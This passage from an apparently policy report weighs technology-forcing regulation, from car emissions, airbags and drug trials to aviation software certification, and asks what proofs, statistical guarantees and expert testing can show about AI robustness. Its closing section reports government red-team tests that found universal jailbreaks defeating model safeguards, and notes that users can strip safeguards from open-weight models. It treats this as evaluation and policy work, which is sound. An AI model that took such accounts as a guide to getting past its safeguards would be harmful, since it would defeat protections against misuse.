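In *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (2011), Lee, Veloso and Hounshell used patent records to look for the effect of the limits. According to the 2007 version of the study, they searched US patents by official patent class and by combinations of seven keywords, such as "catalytic converter" and "exhausts". They then read the abstracts to remove duplicates and irrelevant patents, such as those for power-station catalysts. This left 2,098 successful applications that firms had filed between 1970 and 1998, slightly more than half of them from suppliers.

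To measure how demanding the rules were in each year, they used official estimates of what emission controls added to the cost of a car. They divided the 29 years into seven periods and estimated, for each period, how closely patenting followed the previous year's cost. The model accounted for the total number of car patents, so that a general boom in car research would not look like an effect of the limits. A second version allowed for lasting differences between the 15 firms with the most patents.

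Patenting rose with cost in 1970–73 and 1990–93, when Congress had just passed or was passing its two most ambitious sets of limits. Each extra unit of cost went with about 6% more patents in the first period and about 0.3% more in the second. Patenting did not clearly rise with cost in the other periods. The number of patents fell from the mid-1970s, as Congress and the EPA postponed deadlines, and stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s. Both carmakers and suppliers responded. American firms became more inventive relative to foreign ones, but only in the early years.

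Lee and colleagues take the larger effect in 1970–73 as evidence that stricter limits produce more innovation. That comparison is shaky, because controls were much cheaper before converters arrived, so one extra unit of cost was a bigger proportional change. The main result also depends on treating the periods separately. In *Innovation and Technology Policy* (2007), Lee, Hounshell and Veloso fitted one average relationship to the whole period from 1968 to 1998 and found no significant link between cost and emissions patents. They attribute this to the 1980s, when Congress added no new limits but the cost of controls stayed high. Their explanation is plausible, but a finding that depends on the choice of model deserves some caution. The cost measure also partly reflects innovation itself, since inventing a more elaborate device raises the estimate.

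Patent counts are also an imperfect measure of invention, because firms keep some inventions secret and a trivial improvement counts as much as the three-way catalyst. The researchers could not tell whether the extra work on emissions took engineers away from other projects. If it did, the emission limits may have redirected research without increasing the total amount. Patents also don't show whether anyone bought cars that contained the inventions.

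More recent evidence supports the idea that a limit must be demanding to prompt invention. Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2021), in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, studied how limits on fuel use and carbon dioxide affected car patents from 2000 to 2016. They measured how far the average maker still had to improve to meet the latest announced target, and counted a limit only if it was mandatory and stricter than current performance. On this measure, limits strongly increased patenting of clean technology, especially electric and hydrogen cars. Earlier studies had found no robust effect of fuel-economy standards on patents. Rozendaal and Vollebergh suggest those standards may have been too weak, because makers could comply with cheaper technology they already had.

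Patents are only one way to judge the Clean Air Act. Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues write in their review of the law that researchers have not yet rigorously evaluated its specific technology requirements. The historical record is good evidence that the limits changed what carmakers built, but it is not enough to measure the change precisely.

### Why airbags took longer

At almost the same time, the US government tried to force a safety technology on the same companies. By 1970 most cars had seat belts, but only 25–30% of motorists wore them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) therefore ordered carmakers to install passive protection, which works without any action by the occupant. The deadline was July 1973 for front seats and a year later for all seats. The test used a crash dummy in frontal collisions at up to 30 miles per hour. NHTSA didn't specify a device in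 the rule, but officials made it clear that they meant airbags.

GM put airbags in 1,000 test cars and ordered sensors for 100,000 more. It sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976, then stopped offering them. Ford preferred an interlock, which prevents a car from starting until the occupants buckle up, and NHTSA accepted this as an alternative. Airbags returned in large numbers only after Chrysler made them standard in its domestic cars in 1988, about 15 years after the original deadline.

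Gerard and Lave's *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005) covers the emissions case, and their *Experiments in technology forcing* (2007) compares it with airbags. They conclude that politics and the regulatory process explain the difference, rather than cost or complexity. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the power to delay is central to Gerard and Lave's argument. Once the EPA had used its one-year extension, only an act of Congress could allow further delay, whereas NHTSA could postpone its own deadlines. A carmaker that spent money on lobbying NHTSA instead of on engineering therefore had a better chance of success.

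The courts further weakened NHTSA's position. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court accepted that the agency could demand technology that did not yet exist, but blocked the rule because the crash dummy was specified too loosely to give every carmaker the same test. Mashaw and Harfst find that defeats in court helped shift NHTSA from writing new rules towards recalling defective cars. When it later returned to rulemaking, it mostly required carmakers to put existing technology in more cars.

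Lee and colleagues object that this explanation ignores the details of the technology. A device that GM could fit to 1,000 cars was not necessarily ready for millions, and there were early doubts about whether airbags were safe for people sitting out of position. Buyers also showed little interest until the 1980s, and Graham (1989), whom Lee and colleagues cite, credits the airbag's return mainly to market demand. The cases also differ because an airbag protects the person who buys it, so demand for it could eventually grow, while few people would ever have paid for cleaner exhaust.

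Lee and colleagues counted 6,357 car safety patents from 1968 to 1998. The number rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s and rose again in the 1990s, much as emissions patents did. Airbag patents rose significantly with the cost of required safety equipment, but seat-belt patents did not. If the rule caused the increase, it led to inventions long before it put airbags in ordinary cars. A weakly enforced limit can lead to research without getting the product to the public.

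### Drug trials after 1962

A requirement can also force companies to produce better evidence. Under a 1938 law, American drug companies had to show that a new medicine was safe, but not that it worked. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would approve a drug.

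A controlled trial compares patients who take a drug with similar patients who do not. If 70 of 100 patients recover on a new drug and 68 of 100 recover on a dummy pill, the trial gives little reason to believe the drug works. A doctor who saw only the first group might think it does. In terms of the earlier certificate example, a controlled trial makes a useless product less likely to pass.

Carpenter (2010) argues in *Reputation and Power* that the FDA shaped the concepts and methods of modern drug research as well as policing its results. The agency's 1963 rules divided human testing into the three phases that companies still use, and in 1970 it spelled out what a well-controlled study must contain. British researchers had already published a randomised trial of streptomycin in 1948, so the FDA did not invent the controlled trial. But companies that needed approval now had to pay for trials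 by law, which turned a method that a few researchers used into a routine and created steady work for statisticians and clinical researchers.

Peltzman (1973) found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the 1962 law to about 16 a year afterwards. He used the pattern before 1962, including the size of the drug market, to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed essentially the whole drop to the law. He also concluded that few drugs had been ineffective before 1962, so patients had lost more from missing out on new medicines than they had gained from better screening.

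One reply is that a count of new drugs gives a useless pill the same weight as a major advance. When the FDA reviewed drugs that had entered the market between 1938 and 1962, it found roughly 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective, which is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's view that the market had already screened them well. Another is that innovation was slowing elsewhere too. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American research productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the stricter rules, those rules roughly halved it, which is a large effect but smaller than Peltzman's estimate.

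The drug law therefore improved the science of testing and probably reduced the number of products. Requiring costly evidence for AI systems could have both effects, especially if small developers could not afford the tests.

### Four conditions for AI robustness

**The target was measurable.** Emissions limits in grams per mile gave engineers a number to work towards and regulators a number to enforce. Ford and Engelhard still argued over fuel and driving cycles, and Volkswagen later wrote software that cut emissions only during official tests. The airbag rule had problems with its test dummy. AI can meet this condition for natural robustness on a defined task. For example, a bank could limit an invoice agent to one wrong payment in 1,000 across a list of changed templates, rephrased instructions and software faults. A general demand that a model be "robust" does not meet the condition.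 Adversarial robustness meets it only partly, because attackers adapt to the system and a fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date.

**A plausible technical path.** Catalytic converters already worked on mining machinery when Congress set limits for cars that looked impossible, and engineers knew which problems they had to solve. Natural robustness has a comparable path, since most of the models the Princeton group tested already coped well with faulty tools. There is not yet a comparable path to making models themselves resist hostile instructions, and OpenAI's own protections only reduce the risk. A limit on the whole system looks more achievable. If software outside the model lets an agent pay only accounts that a clerk has approved, a fraudster who fools the model still cannot direct money to a new account.

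A penalty has to be credible to make companies invest in safer technology. Suppose a carmaker can develop a device for $200 million or do nothing and risk losing $1 billion in sales. Development pays only if the maker thinks the chance of enforcement is above 20%. If every maker fails to meet the limit, enforcing it would shut down the industry, so few makers will expect enforcement. Honda's engine mattered because it showed that the country could have a strict limit and still have new cars. In AI, a single bank can credibly refuse an agent that fails its test. A government's threat to keep every frontier model off the market would be much less believable unless at least one developer could pass, and weaker still if the regulator could postpone its own deadlines, as NHTSA could.

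Engelhard and other outside suppliers gave regulators information that carmakers had a reason to withhold, and they could build a converter without redesigning the engine. Outside firms can likewise build filters, payment controls and monitoring tools that fit around an AI model. But if robustness has to come from training, outside firms are in a weaker position, because training requires access to the model and a great deal of computing power. Engelhard's role would then fall to competing AI developers, who could win customers by meeting a limit that a rival had called impossible.

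## How does certification in aviation and automated driving reward better methods?

Limits on car exhaust worked partly because engineers could measure the result in a laboratory. Aviation also has a numerical limit, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but nobody can measure so low a rate before an aircraft enters service. Authorities therefore judge aircraft software mostly by how its makers wrote and checked it. Such process requirements usually give developers little reason to look for better methods. Aviation's partial remedy is certification credit, in which the certifier accepts one kind of evidence, such as a mathematical proof, in place of another, such as tests.

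### What aircraft software must show

American and European aircraft makers follow DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued in 2011 to replace a 1992 version. Engineers first assess what would happen if the software failed. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) explains that the ratings range from "catastrophic", which could mean several deaths and the loss of the aircraft, to "no effect". Each rating corresponds to a level from A to E. Software at a higher level must meet more objectives, such as showing that the code complies with the design, and someone other than the author must check more of them.

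| Level | Effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | No limit | 0 | 0 |

The failure rates are targets for the aircraft's systems, and DO-178C does not require developers to demonstrate them for software. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, the software's level determines how rigorous development and testing must be. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance in *AC 20-115D* (2017), developers should satisfy every objective for their software's level and produce records showing that they have.

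Much of the work is tracing. Engineers break each requirement for the aircraft into requirements for the software, then for single functions, and finally into code. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas et al., 2018) describes an Airbus function that checks whether a data transfer has finished. The function must read a status register once, then report "busy" if one bit is set, "error" if the transfer has ended and another bit is set, and "OK" otherwise. A reviewer can match each line of the function to one of these requirements, and each requirement to a test. Testing is incomplete until every requirement has a test, and code without a requirement should not be there.

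Developers must also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Suppose the software allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has selected it. At level C, every line must run at least once. At level B, the tests must also make the whole condition true at least once and false at least once. At level A, they must also show that each part of the condition can change the result by itself, which takes three tests here: one with both parts true, one with only the first part false, and one with only the second part false. A condition with ten parts needs at least 11 tests, fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations.

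*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports no deaths since 1992 from aircraft software that failed to implement its requirements. But the requirements can be wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software followed its requirements by pushing the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor.

This verification is expensive. Moy and Ledinot cite projects that spend up to seven times as much on it as on other development work, and Brahmi and colleagues put it at about 70% of development costs.

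### Why testing alone is not enough

Suppose a system runs for *t* hours without failing. If its true failure rate is *λ* per hour, the chance of such a clean run is *e*^(−*λt*). The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would make the clean run only 5% likely:

*e*^(−*λt*) = 0.05, so *λ* ≈ 3/*t*

After 3,000 hours without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the system fails less than once per 1,000 hours. Showing fewer than one failure per billion hours with the same confidence would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would take 1,000 years to log those hours. These figures hold only if test conditions match real use and nobody changes the software in the meantime.

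Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion for an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. If a system just met that target, testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

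Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the bugs found in an earlier experiment, in which the failure rate of one program fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target for a typical flight-control system, and the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing to find.

Another idea is to have separate teams write the same program and compare the results. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million. But different programmers can make mistakes on the same hard cases. Butler and Finelli found no sound basis for assuming independence at such low failure rates, because confirming it would again take an impractical amount of testing.

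### How a proof can replace a test

A proof can cover every possible input. The status register in the Airbus example holds 32 bits, so it has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a tester would try only a handful. In a technique called unit proof, an engineer writes the function's requirements as logical formulas, and a tool tries to prove that the code satisfies them for all values. For this function, the tool finished the proof without human help.

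Without certification credit, a proof is an extra expense. Suppose testing one part of an aircraft's software costs $10 million and proving that it meets the same requirements costs $6 million. A developer that has to run the tests anyway would pay $16 million for both. If the certifier accepts the proofs instead, the developer saves $4 million compared with testing, and anyone who invents a cheaper way to prove software correct has customers for it.

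The 1992 standard let developers propose alternative methods, but Airbus had to get the authorities to agree to its use of proofs. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, made the use of proofs official. Engineers from companies that already used proofs helped to write it. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny (who worked for Airbus) and colleagues, describes the effort.

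The credit has conditions. Measuring how much code the tests exercise makes no sense if there are no tests, so DO-333 substitutes four other checks:

- Developers must prove each requirement and justify every assumption behind the proof, such as the range of values that a sensor can send.
- They must show that the requirements specify an output for every possible input.
- They must confirm that no output depends on data it should not depend on.
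- They must look for code that serves no requirement, which still takes a human reviewer.

A proof about source code counts only if the developer also shows that the compiler preserved the proved properties when it produced the machine code that the aircraft runs. Airbus still tests timing and how the software interacts with hardware. A proof also cannot reveal that a requirement is missing or wrong, so it would not have corrected the 737 MAX's reliance on one sensor.

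### What the manufacturers gained

Airbus has used unit proof in development since 2002, according to *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues. By 2013, unit proof had replaced some of the tests for critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, particularly because it made maintenance easier, but they don't say how much less.

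Dassault, which makes business jets, experimented with proofs that its flight-control software behaves properly when it receives abnormal inputs. The proofs replaced a manual analysis that took about one person-month for every software release. An expert needed about a person-month to set up the proofs, after which a separate team could rerun them. Dassault therefore saved nothing on the first release and about a person-month on each later one, or about nine person-months over ten releases.

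Airbus later aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. In 2018, Brahmi and colleagues reported that the company had not reached this target. They were confident of a 50% gain but had no definite measurements. Engineers could verify about 90% of the code by unit proof, and the tools completed about 90% of those proofs automatically after an engineer had done some groundwork.

These figures all come from companies that had chosen the method, but they are reasonable evidence that proofs can make assurance cheaper. It is harder to tell whether proofs also make aircraft safer, because so few accidents come from coding errors.

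Demand for cheaper evidence also influenced some research. The work at Airbus drew on university and industrial laboratories, and Souyris and colleagues list seven research projects behind it. One resulting tool, Astrée, can prove that a program will never produce certain errors, such as a number too large for the computer to store. General tools of this kind raise many false alarms, so Astrée's designers specialised it for control programs like those at Airbus, and it could then handle 500,000 lines of code. After DO-333 appeared, NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* came out of a 2012 contract with Boeing and Rockwell Collins to help companies adopt the new methods.

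However, Airbus was already publishing research on proofs around 1999, more than a decade before DO-333. The high cost of compulsory verification and the chance of a special agreement with the authorities were apparently enough to start the work. None of these accounts gives the sums involved, so we can't tell from them how much research money the official credit added.

### Why machine learning does not fit

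In 2019, EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, set up a joint committee on AI. Its first task was to check whether existing standards suit machine learning, and SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) contains that review. The problem, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), is that training sets a model's internal numbers automatically, and nobody can match an individual number to a requirement. People design conventional software for others to inspect, and they can trace its code to requirements.

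Engineers building a camera system to find the runway cannot break that task into smaller requirements that describe every runway in fog, at dusk or under snow, so they supply thousands of example images instead. Measuring code coverage is of little use, because a typical neural network performs the same additions and multiplications on every image, and a single picture can exercise every line of code. Proof is also limited, because it requires an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody can write a formula that picks out all images of runways. Researchers can prove some narrow properties of neural networks, such as that a slight change in brightness will not alter an answer.

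*Technical Discipline*, an FAA page on the agency's machine-learning research, concludes that safety assurance for machine-learning systems cannot rely on traditional methods. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an American report from June 2026, still found uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence.

### What aviation authorities have proposed

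The joint committee's draft standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, relies on what it calls learning assurance. Developers would set requirements for the model's performance and data quality, and control each step of training. They would also distinguish the learned part of a system from the conventional software around it, which could still follow DO-178C.

The first edition would cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and would exclude levels A and B. The model would also have to stop learning before it entered service. SAE International and EUROCAE present these limits as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology.

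The 3/*t* rule suggests another reason to stop at level C. Showing that a system meets the level C target of one failure per 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 copies could complete in about four months. Level B would take the same copies 34 years. Developers can therefore check a level C model largely by its results, without the detailed tracing that machine learning makes impossible.

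The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. The committee had hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its own AI rules, partly to apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the first proposal came out in November 2025 and covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal initially limits how critical the AI's role can be and bars continued learning in safety-related systems. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial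 Intelligence for Aviation* says EASA has left reinforcement learning and generative AI for later.

Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also released a concept paper on reinforcement learning and on advanced automation, where there may be no person present, but it is technical guidance open for comment.

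The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates learned AI, which stays fixed in operation, from learning AI, which keeps adapting and may become less safe as a result (Military Aerospace, *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*).

A language model that helped fly an aircraft would therefore fall outside both the draft standard and EASA's first proposal. This caution limits the reward for research. Under the draft standard, a developer that found a much better way to assure a neural network could not use it to qualify for level A or B, where the evidence would be most valuable. The developer would have to wait for a later edition or persuade the authorities to accept an alternative, as Airbus did two decades ago.

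### Automated driving

The testing problem is milder for road traffic, because people already accept a much higher death rate there than in aviation. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*t* rule, automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

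Injuries are more common than deaths, so evidence about them accumulates faster. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless trips by Waymo's taxis with human driving and found that the taxis had fewer injury crashes. But a company can gather this much data only by putting its cars on public roads, so whoever permits the first trips needs other evidence of safety.

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard that the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. It calls for a safety case and an independent assessment. It sets no maximum crash rate and lets the developer choose the tests, but it lists many hazards and common mistakes that the developer has to address.

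*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan et al., 2026) argues that safety cases suit AI because conventional standards call for engineers to specify the right output for every input, which they cannot do for AI. The paper, which is mainly about industrial machines, also recommends checking the safety case after release. For example, if a safety case includes the claim that a system reliably detects people, the developer can monitor how often the system misses someone in successive camera frames. Five misses in a row might show that the claim no longer holds and that engineers need to investigate.

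A safety case can reward better methods, since an assessor might accept fewer miles of road testing if the developer has a more realistic simulator or a better monitor. But the reward is less certain than in aviation, where DO-333 specifies which tests a proof can replace and on what conditions. A developer of automated vehicles has to guess how much a given simulation will count. Locherer and colleagues report a similar uncertainty in machinery, where the bodies that approve safety components under EU law have no established method for assessing AI. A company that doesn't know how much its evidence will count has less reason to spend money on improving it.

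International rules could make this more predictable. Many countries approve new vehicles under regulations from WP.29, a United Nations forum. Its Regulation 157, from 2020, covers only systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. A broader regulation on automated driving systems would combine a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests on tracks and public roads, and reports on problems after sale. WP.29 scheduled a vote on it for June 2026. New regulations take at least six months to come into force, so this one could apply from about January 2027 at the earliest.

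### How far the comparison holds

Aircraft software changes slowly enough for its makers to reuse their evidence. Dassault's experts had to revisit their proofs only when the algorithms changed substantially. AI developers often replace a model within months, which should make reusable evidence more valuable. But a new training run can alter every parameter in the model, so a test result or proof for the old version may not hold for the new one.

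Popular AI systems do have the advantage of accumulating experience very quickly. If 10,000 copies of an agent each run for three months without a serious failure, they provide about 22 million hours of evidence. By the 3/*t* rule, that supports a claim that the failure rate is below one per 7 million hours, close to the level B target. The calculation works only if someone would notice any failures and if failures happen by chance rather than because of an attacker. The draft aviation standard avoids the problem of attackers by excluding information security.

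Aviation engineers also know what each function is for. A company that buys an agent to pay invoices can likewise define a correct payment and rate the harm from a wrong one. The developer of a general-purpose model can't do this for every customer. The same model might summarise a contract for one and give medical advice to another, so assigning it a single severity level would make little sense.

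When an aircraft crashes, independent investigators recover its flight recorders, look for the cause and publish what they find. Other manufacturers can then correct the same mistake in their own requirements. AI has no equally well-established system of investigation, and many of its failures go unnoticed or are known only to the company where they happened. Without such investigations, a developer can meet every written requirement and never learn that one is missing.

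Aviation's slow pace of setting standards would also be a problem. DO-178C took nineteen years to replace the 1992 standard, and the joint committee on AI has spent seven years on a standard that still excludes most of the techniques behind today's leading models.

Aviation's methods transfer most easily to the ordinary software around a model. For example, a few lines of conventional code can limit an invoice agent to paying approved accounts. An engineer can trace those lines to a requirement and prove that they enforce it whatever the model requests, so the proof still holds if the developer replaces the model. The proof does not show that the agent chose the right approved account or the right amount.

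## What can be shown today about the robustness and predictability of AI?

A bank can require an invoice agent to choose the right account and amount only if someone can measure how often it does so. Evidence can come from mathematical proofs, statistical guarantees, deliberate attacks by experts, or tests of how well people can forecast an agent's failures. Proofs give the strongest guarantee, but researchers can produce them only for networks far smaller than today's language models. Attacks and forecasts work on models of any size but guarantee much less.

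### Proofs about small networks

A trained neural network is a fixed calculation, so it is possible to prove facts about its output. Consider a tiny network that compares the amount on an invoice, *a*, with the amount on the purchase order, *b*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It has two hidden units, each of which replaces a negative number with zero:

*h*₁ = max(0, *a* − *b*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *b* − *a*)

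The output is *h*₁ + *h*₂, and the network flags the invoice for a clerk if the output exceeds 0.35.

Suppose an invoice has *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5. The output is 0.1, so the network does not flag the invoice. But the scanner may misread either amount by up to 0.1, and the company wants to know that no such misreading can trigger a false alarm. Nobody can test every possible pair of readings, so a verification tool works with ranges. Here *a* lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and *b* between 0.4 and 0.6, so *h*₁ is at most 0.3 and *h*₂ is at most 0.1. This limits their sum to at most 0.4, but that limit is above the threshold, so the tool has not yet ruled out a false alarm.

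This bound is looser than necessary because the two units can't both be positive, so the tool considers two cases. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, then *h*₂ is zero and the output is at most 0.3. If *a* is smaller, then *h*₁ is zero and the output is at most 0.1. Both limits are below 0.35, which proves the property for every possible misreading. With a threshold of 0.25, the tool would have found a counterexample instead, such as *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.4, which give an output of 0.3.

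Splitting makes verification computationally demanding. Each hidden unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 hidden units could have more than 10⁹⁰ cases. Practical tools calculate tight ranges first and split only when necessary.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 verification tools performed on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

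Neural network verification is growing quickly. The main track of the field's annual competition had eight teams and 16 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 11 teams and 24 sets in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the 2026 runner-up, which settled 3,108 problems, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

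Verification tools can have bugs too, which matters if a certifier relies on them. The contest awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The winner gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94 such answers. The organisers eventually want each tool to produce a proof that other software can check, so that nobody has to trust the tool.

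### How far proofs reach

The 94% success rate applies to networks that are small by current standards. One set of problems uses 45 networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has only five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Engineers can state exactly what such a network should do in a given situation, which makes it well suited to proof. The largest network in the contest has 138 million parameters, but only 18 problems use it. The contest also includes a set of image classifiers that use the transformer, the architecture used in language models. These classifiers have at most 76,000 parameters, a millionth as many as a language model with 76 billion.

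The contest includes some text problems. In one set, a network must recognise certain sentences, such as a user's question about whether a chatbot is human, however the user phrases them. The researchers rephrase each sentence in many ways, and a separate language model turns each version into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers then draw the smallest box that contains all the versions, and the tool tries to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. But the network has only about 4,000 parameters, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers or any new phrasing that falls outside the box.

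Models with proved robustness are usually less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers so that their robustness could be proved, and tested each on 10,000 images. The permitted change is how much an attacker may alter each colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

| Images | Permitted change | Correct on unchanged images | Proved correct for every permitted change | Unsettled after 1,000 seconds |
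|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

A buyer who required a tolerance of 8 instead of 2 would get a classifier that makes many more mistakes on ordinary photographs.

A wider version of the first network was correct on 85.4% of unchanged images, but Kaulen could prove that it stayed correct under attack on only 60.3%. The verification tool ran out of time on another 14.3%, so the true figure could be as high as 74.6%. If a requirement set a minimum for proved accuracy, a developer could sometimes meet it by using a faster verification tool on the same network. Such a requirement would therefore create demand for better tools as well as more robust networks.

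Two tools in the contest can also handle larger networks by sampling their behaviour, but they then give a guarantee with a stated probability rather than a proof.

### Randomised smoothing

Statistical guarantees can apply to classifiers of any size because they do not require access to a network's internal calculations. The best-known example is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

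Randomized smoothing classifies an image by vote. Software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and runs the classifier on all of them. The most common label becomes the answer. If an attacker alters the original image slightly, the new noisy copies look much like the old ones, so the vote can't change much.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of *s*, and the most common label wins a share *p* of all possible noisy copies. No change smaller than the following radius can alter the smoothed answer:

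*radius* = *s* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a share into a number of standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With *s* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. With *p* = 0.9 it is 0.64, and with *p* = 0.5 it is zero, because even the smallest change to the input could change the result of the vote.

The formula comes from the worst case for the defender, in which a flat boundary separates the winning label from the others and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the right side, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations of the noise away from the original image. An attacker who moves the image that far puts half the copies on the wrong side. Cohen et al. proved that no other shape of boundary lets the attacker succeed with a smaller change.

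Nobody can check all possible noisy copies, so testers estimate *p* from a sample. By the 3/*t* rule, if 300 copies in a row get the same label, a tester can be 95% confident that *p* is at least 0.99. Testing more copies increases the guaranteed radius only slowly, and even a million copies with the same label would raise it to just 2.3. More noise increases the radius for a given *p*, but it also makes images harder to recognise. The guarantee covers only whether the label stays the same, so a smoothed classifier can consistently give the wrong label.

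The radius measures the total change to an image, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its colour values, which range from 0 to 1. A small photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If an attacker spreads a change of 1.16 evenly over them, each one moves by about 0.02, which a person would barely notice. The guarantee fits attacks that make tiny changes like these to a picture to fool a classifier.

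Distances of this kind mean little for language. "Pay this invoice" and "Never pay this invoice" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while two polite requests for the same payment may have no words in common. Tamponi and colleagues cite a definition that measures the robustness of a text classifier by how much word substitution it takes to change its answer. A guarantee of that type could cover a few swapped words, but the fraudsters in October wrote whole new instructions. A language model also produces long answers instead of choosing from a few labels, and many different answers may be acceptable, so it is often unclear what the copies should vote on.

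### Attacks by expert testers

The main evidence about the adversarial robustness of large language models comes from people who try to make them fail. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add monitoring software to catch what gets through. A jailbreak is an attack that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on two years of the institute's tests. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, but the effort required rose sharply in one comparison of two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to defeat the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Defeating the later model's safeguards took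 more than seven hours and required a new attack.

This comparison is encouraging, but each search time comes from a single evaluation of one model, and luck can make such a search much shorter or longer. Biological misuse is also among the most heavily defended areas. The institute found jailbreaks for other kinds of request much faster, and some recent models were still vulnerable to basic attacks that anyone could find. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were especially hard to protect because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't update copies it doesn't control.

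A more capable model is not necessarily harder to attack. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). The institute attributes the variation mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences. If that is right, a requirement could improve resistance by making this effort more profitable. However, the institute's results don't show that any outside requirement prompted the improvements so far.

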